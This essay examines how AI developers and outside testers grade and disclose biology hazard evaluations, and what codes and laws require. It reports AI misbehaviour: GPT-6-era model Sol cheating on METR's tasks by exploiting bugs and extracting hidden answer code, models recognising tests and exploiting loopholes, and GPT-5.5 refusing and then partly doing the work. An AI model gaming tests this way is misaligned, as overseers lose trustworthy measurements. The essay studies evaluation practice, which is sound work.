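The long-form questions in the o3 report had 22 applicable criteria, the number for a test with a grader and no human baseline, which fits OpenAI's description of an autograder. ProtocolQA Open-Ended had 20, the number for a test with a human baseline and no grading criteria. The reviewers therefore seem to have applied no criteria for human or model grading to ProtocolQA Open-Ended, although a person or a model had to judge its answers. This inference is uncertain because the same arithmetic implies that they did apply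 grading criteria to Anthropic's LAB-Bench questions, which are multiple choice.

Ho and Berg read the same o3 report differently. Their note sorts OpenAI's four biology tests into one open-ended test graded by an autograder, two closed-ended tests scored automatically, and one open-ended test graded manually. The manually graded test must be ProtocolQA, since the virology and tacit-knowledge tests are multiple choice and the long-form questions had the autograder. If Ho and Berg are right, people graded ProtocolQA in spring 2025, and OpenAI may have switched to a model later, when it began repeating the test for each new release. In that case, o3's score and Astra's would not be directly comparable. Otherwise, two careful readers took OpenAI's silence about the grader to mean that people graded the test.

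Their count for Claude Opus 4 has a similar gap. They list three of its ten biology tests as uplift trials or red teaming, four as closed-ended or automatically graded, and two as manually graded. They could not classify the tenth, the creative biology questions, because Anthropic did not make clear how open-ended they were. One of the manually graded tests is the set of 33 knowledge questions. By elimination, the other is probably either the long-form virology tasks or the short computational tasks, although Anthropic did not say that people graded either.

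Outside reviews make it more likely that people, rather than a model, graded Gemini's answers to Google's open-ended questions about weapons. Ho and Berg counted these questions as manually graded, and the Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 that experts in the field had led the assessment.

OpenAI's long-form questions are the only written biology test in these reports for which the developer described both a model grader and a check on it. Under STREAM, OpenAI's wording in the GPT-5 card would probably earn full credit for identifying the grader, at most half credit for validation, and none for the grading process.

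### How much the biology tests reveal

Ho and Berg mainly asked whether the tests measure the risk that an amateur could make a biological weapon. They considered SecureBio's virology test much more informative than the two other common benchmarks. Its questions target the practical knowledge needed to work with animal viruses, and its writers chose questions whose answers are not on the internet.

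The reviewers questioned how realistic LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, is. Its questions draw on published information about biology in general, and it is unclear how closely the errors that FutureHouse inserted into protocols resemble the ones people make in a laboratory. An attacker could also look up the correct version of a public protocol. The reviewers thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because researchers built the set to study how to make models forget hazardous knowledge.

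The two reviewers argue that low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones, because a model that does badly probably adds little risk, while a model that does well may or may not be able to help someone in practice. This is another reason to worry about overly strict grading, which produces low scores that readers have reason to trust. Low scores were also disappearing. Models scored below experts on most public biology benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above them on most by mid-2025.

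Ho and Berg also found an apparent mistake in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the virology test saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline, but the best score at the time was o3's 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI's description of TroubleshootingBench as nearly saturated may have the same problem.

Sceptics about the risk raise two further objections that these tests do not fully address. They say that making a biological weapon takes physical skill that people learn only by doing the work, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg accepted both points in part, but noted that virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles and that many people already have access to laboratories. They thought that physical laboratory trials, perhaps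 every six months instead of for every model, would be the most convincing answer. They did not think trials would settle the matter, because a trial could set too easy a task or end long before a determined attacker would give up.

The reviewers concluded that the tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stricter safeguards to Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger. In 2024, OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from similarly ambiguous evidence when it kept o1-preview below High. The companies' approaches differ over who should bear the burden of proof, and better grading would not resolve that. An unreliable score leads to more protection under Anthropic's May 2025 approach, but could lead to less under OpenAI's 2024 approach.

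### Thresholds and the case for overall judgement

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified clear risk thresholds for individual tests. Anthropic had, but the reviewers could not work out where some of its numbers came from, including the fivefold uplift, which no group could reach if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic also did not define its "raw uplift" of 0.8. The reviewers suggested that it may be the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the assisted group's score. If so, 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold uplift and also out of reach.

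Both companies have since changed what they publish. Anthropic used a twofold uplift as a warning sign in its later trials with virologists. Opus 4.5 nearly reached it, so the threshold was at least attainable. OpenAI lists a threshold beside each biology score in the Astra card. These changes answer the complaint that readers had no thresholds, but readers still can't tell from the cards how results on several tests combine into a decision.

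Reed and colleagues criticised the reports because none stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. They wanted developers to describe in advance a set of results that would indicate a substantially higher level of risk. The usual defence is that the science of testing is too immature for fixed rules, so it is better for people to weigh all the evidence together. The reviewers accepted this as a justifiable reason not to set binding thresholds, and proposed that the set of results be indicative, so that a developer could revise it as it learned more.

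Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same vagueness in the policies that the test results feed into. They work at SaferAI, which assesses how companies manage AI risk, and they scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

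Combining the companies' highest scores would have earned only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers thresholds. That was the lowest result for any area, compared with 75% for governance. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The researchers acknowledge that flexible wording may be practical when so much is technically uncertain. The scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, so a company that tests carefully but promises little would score badly.

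Vague thresholds also make grading errors harder to criticise. If a developer has committed to act at 54%, outsiders can calculate how strict the grader would have to be to change the outcome. They cannot show that a mistake in one score mattered if the developer has committed only to consider the evidence as a whole.

Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened companies' earlier promises without clear justification. They warned that outsiders can't easily tell a weakened promise from a sensible update unless the company publishes a log of changes with reasons. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that an independent panel had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

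### Ratings and surveys that pass over the grader

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. In information sharing, which has ten indicators, one company got a B+, two got a B−, and the other six got grades from D+ to D−.

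Mistral, which came last overall, told the AFP news agency that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. That may explain some low marks for safeguards, but it has little bearing on whether a company reports its test results. NDTV's version of the AFP story, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, adds that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey.

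The index is much coarser than STREAM. In its July 2025 evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute described the level of detail in Anthropic's biology and chemistry disclosure for Opus 4 as high and in Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate. Reed and colleagues also ranked Anthropic's report above Google's, but the best-documented test in Anthropic's report met fewer than half of the applicable STREAM criteria, even with partial credit. A report can include many tests without explaining how the developer graded them.

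The Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets also have no entry for the grader. For GPT-5, the institute noted that OpenAI had disclosed its elicitation setup, human and expert baselines, and quantitative measures. It did not record that OpenAI had named the model that graded the long-form questions and had an expert check it. OpenAI got no visible credit for this disclosure, and developers that omitted it lost nothing, so a company that responds to rankings would sensibly work on baselines and thresholds first. The institute found less to record for Meta's Llama 4, since Meta had mentioned expert-designed tests for weapons risks without describing their scope or method.

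The original model card format may help explain why grading is so easy to leave out. Researchers proposed it in 2019 as a general description of a model. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and does not prescribe how to link each reported capability to the test, prompts and scoring behind it. Developers have since added long safety sections, but these have no agreed place to name the grader.

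In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much is missing from published results in general, using about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party had both published a result, the outside party had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developer none.

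This survey covers benchmarks of every kind, so it does not establish how often hazard results lack the same details. But two of its findings apply to any score that only a developer has reported. Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of cases. If different organisations' scores on ordinary benchmarks differ that often, a margin of two or three points over a hazard threshold, such as GPT-6 Luna's on TroubleshootingBench, needs more support than one company's result.

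The second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that testing models before release had become harder because models now more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The report appeared in February 2026 and made no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Its warning is mainly a criticism of elicitation and test design, but a model grader can also be a loophole if a model learns to write answers that the grader scores highly.

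For their survey, Reuel and colleagues had two reviewers independently sort 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation. They published how well the reviewers agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.865 to 0.895 for the simpler categories. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no agreement figure for any grader, human or model, in the biology sections of their cards from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos 5.

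## Outside testers, and what codes and laws require

An outside tester can ask a model its own questions before release, read the full answers and repeat tests under different settings, while a reader of the system card sees only what the developer chose to summarise. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all use, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filters for biological content turned off. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the models.

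This access revealed behaviour that a percentage score would not show. In ABLE, a set of nine protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 often said it could not help and then did part of the work anyway. On the planning task, every run contained a refusal, but the model often then researched an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original one. When OpenAI adjusts Astra's scores, it counts a refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio's adjustment drops any run that contains a refusal, even if the run earned marks. Neither adjustment measures how much help a model gives after refusing.

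The scientists could also judge answers using knowledge that isn't in any answer key. When they gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, the experiments it proposed largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. Another time, the model misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until someone pointed it out. A model grader without the paper could easily have accepted the confident misreading.

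### Who marks SecureBio's open answers

Many readers first see SecureBio's results in the developer's own card. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on SecureBio's multiple-response tests, in which a model must select every correct option. On the one open-answer test, World Class Biology, GPT-5 averaged 47.6% over ten runs, compared with 44.1% for o3. The difference is probably not due to chance, but a grader that slightly favored GPT-5's style of answer could produce it. OpenAI does not say who or what graded the answers. It gives human baseline scores for the three main multiple-response tests but not for World Class Biology.

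SecureBio gives more detail in its own reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Format | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (322 questions), and similar tests on molecular biology and human pathogens | Multiple response | Answer key |
| World Class Bio (96 questions) | Open answer | A rubric; SecureBio does not state who or what applies it |
| ABC-Bench (three tasks on DNA design and laboratory robots) | Agentic | Algorithms, at least for the DNA designs |
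| ABLE, planning task | Agentic | A model grader with a rubric |
| ABLE, the other eight tasks | Agentic | Mostly comparison with reference files, lists or published data |
| ReproBAIT (rebuilding a published biological AI tool) | Agentic | The rebuilt tool's performance against the original's |

The rubric for World Class Bio contains must-have and must-not-have criteria. The must-not-have criteria let a grader deduct marks from a model that hedges, but a person or a model still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times on each model, producing at least 960 answers per model. At eight minutes per answer, the figure STREAM uses as an illustration, a person would need at least 128 hours to mark them. A model therefore very likely does the marking, as one does for ABLE's planning task. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report does not name a grading model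 for either test or compare the marks with those of experts.

ABLE's planning task shows why the comparison would be useful. The grader had to mark plans that began with a refusal and then described a workflow for a different, safer goal. A strict grader would give such a plan no credit, while a lenient one would credit every step that also appeared in the rubric. The model's score therefore depends on how strict the grader was and how consistently it marked these plans.

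SecureBio also gives figures for GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio that do not match. In its report from April's testing, the newer pre-release version scored 53.2%. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a summary of tests on the next model, Sol scored 68%, "about nine percentage points" above GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%. Leaving out the 4.9% of questions that GPT-5.5 refused would raise 53.2% only to about 56%. The other three points might come from a later version of the model, different settings, or a change to the rubric or the grader. SecureBio gives no reason in the summary.

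How refusals are counted can change the models' ranking. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the World Class Bio questions it answered, but it refused about 16% of the questions, and its score would be about 48% if refusals counted as wrong. GPT-5.5 is ahead of GPT-5.4 if refusals count as wrong and slightly behind if they are left out. SecureBio reports both the refusal rate and the corrected scores, so readers can work this out. Nobody can make a similar correction for grader errors without the grader's error rate.

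OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models in the same family as High in biology and chemistry regardless of these scores. SecureBio's open-answer test would matter more if a developer used it to argue that a model was below a threshold.

### Independence, and what AEF-1 covers

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments that it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, announced the Forum's public launch in *AI Evaluator Forum*, describing the Forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations that work in the public interest.

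SecureBio has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks developers for models close to the release configuration and for versions without safety filters or safety training. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of testing and discloses whether it did, but it refuses any payment that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing.

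Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then redacts. They have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. It goes beyond the standard by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's, where public disclosure is appropriate, to keep its findings from being taken out of context. It also publishes corrections.

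These rules cover who controls an assessment, but SecureBio's account of AEF-1 is less specific about how the assessor reaches a score. In it, SecureBio promises to disclose which evaluations it ran, with which frameworks, agent software, tools and "other settings". A model grader could count as a setting, but the account does not mention graders. In the GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio gives the model's reasoning level, the agent software, the number of runs and the tools available for each ABLE task, but it does not name the grader, so an assessor can evidently apply the standard carefully and still omit that detail.

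There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, but it doesn't justify leaving out the grader's name. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes World Class Bio as one of three SecureBio tests that are not public. When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it withholds solutions and scoring information from them and reports only overall statistics. It also keeps a separate set of questions that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on the two sets to detect leaks. These measures make it harder for a developer to train a model towards the rubric, but they also prevent the developer and the public from checking the marks.

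### One model, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol covered software tasks, not biology, but it gives an unusually open account of a scoring decision. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol made this difficult by cheating, which included exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

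METR had to decide what a detected cheat was worth, and it published the result of each option.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same attempts by the same model. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, and the interval then extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

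METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours that covers statistical uncertainty but not the choice of how to treat cheating. If METR had published only that result, readers would not have seen the effect of that choice. A biology card that gives one score and no information about the grader similarly leaves out the effect of grading choices. OpenAI comes closer to METR's approach by reporting Astra's scores with and without refusals counted as correct. It could do the same for grading by publishing scores from a strict and a lenient reading of the rubric.

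METR's table still depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, for which it gives no error rate. If METR missed some cheating, those attempts counted as successes in all three rows, and even the lowest estimate would be too high. METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, so readers cannot fully reproduce its judgement from the published numbers.

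METR also disclosed limits on its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Both sides understood informally that this review was only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under SecureBio's principles, a developer would not have the right to block unfavourable findings.

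In return, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree", or helpful-only, version of Sol, the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside the company, none of which a card's readers can access. The reasoning is particularly useful for checking a score, because a correct final answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or came across it.

### Running new tests and checking old ones

Frontier Model Forum (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, or to add independent methods and expertise. SecureBio and METR did the second kind of work by running their own tests. Neither reports regrading answers from a test OpenAI had run.

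SecureBio's reports contain no results for ProtocolQA Open-Ended or TroubleshootingBench, where a check would help most because the answers are written and need grading. SecureBio and OpenAI both use the virology test, but it has an answer key, so they can compare scores without worrying about graders. The high scores SecureBio reports for GPT-5.5 on other biology tests make it plausible that OpenAI's models are strong in the laboratory, but they don't help a reader decide whether OpenAI's grader was too strict with Astra's ProtocolQA answers.

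The third-party attestation that STREAM proposes would fill the gap. An outside body would review the withheld rubric, the grading instructions and a sample of graded answers, then state publicly what it had checked. It would not need to design a test or even have access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic cite no such statement about how their biology tests were graded.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) has set out a programme for a working group that will try to make biology evaluation results from different evaluators comparable. The group treats a result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. This is a sensible starting point, because the procedure isn't fully specified if the grader is unknown. But the group uses only public information and general discussion, so it cannot inspect a rubric that a developer withholds.

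### What government evaluators recommend

Government advice about model graders is more explicit than the testers' own standard, at least as SecureBio describes that standard. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff in organisations that test AI systems, including developers.

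The US centre and the UK's AI Security Institute also belong to a ten-member network of government bodies, which includes Canada, the EU, Japan and Singapore. In February, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions, announced in NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* (2026). According to AISI, one open question was what evaluators should disclose, because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

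The network (NAAIMES) followed with its first full guidance in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) recommends that evaluators validate a model grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and calls this one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading. It also suggests using several graders or rubrics, calculating how closely they agree, and correcting the scores with prediction-powered inference.

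Several of its other recommendations would solve problems in the published cards. Evaluators should use the same rubric and grader for every model they compare, which would settle whether OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol are comparable. They should label each version of a test so that readers can trace each score to its version. If they refine a rubric after reading early answers, they should record what they changed and how it affected the results. They should also use one set of questions to adjust a test's protocol and report results from another, a precaution OpenAI does not report taking with its o1-preview grader.

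NAAIMES wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators who use existing tests, and it does not cover how to build a test, interpret the results or run an uplift trial. It tells evaluators to keep "judge logs", a record of how the grading model assessed each answer, but a developer could keep these logs and follow the rest of the grading advice without mentioning any of it in its system card.

In a companion post hosted by ISED, the Canadian government's industry department, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute says evaluators should disclose which model and version did the grading, what prompt it received, and how far humans audited the automated scores. The post gives the example of a model that counts refusals and misclassifies some of them, which would skew the results in one direction. OpenAI's refusal probes and SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores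 both run this risk.

The Canadian institute also proposes that almost all evaluations include a confidence interval for how well the model would do on similar questions. In its example, a model that gets 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's World Class Bio score as 53.2% plus or minus 0.6 points, which appears to reflect only variation between runs of the same 96 questions. With a different set of 96 similar questions, the score could move by up to about 10 points either way, and grading errors would add further uncertainty.

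For hazardous tests, the institute accepts that evaluators must withhold questions and answers. It suggests that they describe how they created and validated the data, and perhaps add invented examples. It distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as governments, that could receive more detail, and from developers, who may need the full findings. Evaluators could publish the grader's name, version and audit rate for nearly any test, but not the full grading prompt for a weapons question, which would normally include the rubric.

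AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises two other companion posts. Singapore's institute recommends combining rule-based, model-based and human evaluation when testing whole AI systems. France's institute advises evaluators with limited time to first ask which decision their work will inform and what results would change it. For graders, the French advice suggests validating ProtocolQA's grader first, because a different mark from that grader could still change a result.

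Good disclosure can be very short. *LABBench2*, a page of results in the UK government's public collection of test code, covers a newer version of the benchmark that includes ProtocolQA. The page discloses in a few lines that Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded four of the question sets and a fixed program scored two others. The model tested was GPT-5.2, from OpenAI, so the grader came from a different developer, which reduces the risk of family bias. The page also compares each score with the original published one. The two scores for the protocol questions were 41.6% and 44.7%, a gap smaller than the standard error of 4.5 points.

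The same notes report that the grader refused to mark nine answers on one set of 168 questions, a problem that developers do not discuss in their biology results. The testers left those nine out instead of counting them as wrong. If a model scored 80% on the other 159, counting the nine as wrong would reduce its score to about 76%. The grader probably refuses more often when the answers concern dangerous biology, because it has its own safety training. This may be why OpenAI used a version of o1-preview from before safety training to mark its long-form questions.

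### The EU's rules

Advice from government institutes is not binding, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply, and its safety and security chapter explains what a good evaluation involves.

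NAAIMES notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is correct within the test, so a grader that marks a quarter of the correct answers wrong would undermine it. Nobody can reproduce a model-graded score without knowing the grader and its instructions. The requirement therefore applies to model graders by implication. But the Code sets no minimum rate at which graders must agree with experts, so each signatory decides how much checking is enough.

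Signatories to the Code send their model reports to the EU's AI Office. They need to publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore learn how a developer graded a test while readers of the system card do not. Signatories should also give outside evaluators appropriate access to the model, but the Code does not define "appropriate".

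Signatories also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official with the right expertise could mark the five answers and compare the marks with the grader's, but five answers are too few to find most problems. For example, the hypothetical strict grader that agrees with experts on 82% of answers would agree with them on all five more than a third of the time.

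The Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to help and impose fines. It could use these powers to obtain a grader's prompt, its marks and records of any human checks. The law does not require it to do so, and a grading error is more likely to attract attention if someone already suspects that the developer placed a model at the wrong level.

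### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is closer to a rule about system cards. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can summarise an assessment without explaining who or what graded the answers. The third-party clause covers outside organisations, so a developer that uses its own model as a grader has nothing extra to report under it.

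Two other parts of the law could apply to grading indirectly. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". NIST's draft and the international network's guidance are both relevant to automated grading and are obvious candidates, but developers don't have to adopt any particular standard. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could cover a developer that falsely claimed to have validated a grader, but a developer that makes no claim about its grader runs little risk.

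SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. This rule would be useful if system cards had a standard entry for the grader, because developers would then have to explain a blank. Without such an entry, a developer can leave the grader out without redacting anything, so the rule requires no explanation.

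New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had the most relevant wording of any of these laws. It would have required developers to keep records of their tests with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", but not required them to publish those records. A third party could not replicate ProtocolQA Open-Ended without the reference answers, the grader and its prompt. New York later amended the act to follow California's approach more closely, so a developer that meets California's disclosure rules probably has to disclose little more about grading in New York.

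Audits could go further than disclosure. California legislated on AI auditors in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. How much an audit reveals about grading depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would confirm that it ran the promised tests and sent the results to the right committee, and the developer would pass even if the grader was badly wrong. To test the grading itself, an auditor would have experts mark a sample of answers without seeing the model's marks, then compare the two.

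### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators could solve the main practical problem with checking a grader, which is limited time and access. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5, which is enough to run its own tests but leaves little time to examine a developer's. An embedded evaluator could read the rubrics on site, follow a grader through several models, notice when staff changed it, and see the scores that a developer considered but did not publish.

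A company that commits to letting evaluators in still has to decide what they may examine. It could embed them to watch its safeguards, its training runs or its internal use of AI agents, all of which may seem more urgent than the grading of a biology test. The pledges would cover grading only if the companies gave evaluators access to test answers, grading instructions and graders' marks.

With that access, one expert could re-mark Astra's ProtocolQA answers in little more than a working week. The evaluator would also need permission to publish the comparison, whatever it showed. METR's agreement with OpenAI gave the company a legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and an evaluator working inside a company would rely almost entirely on such information.
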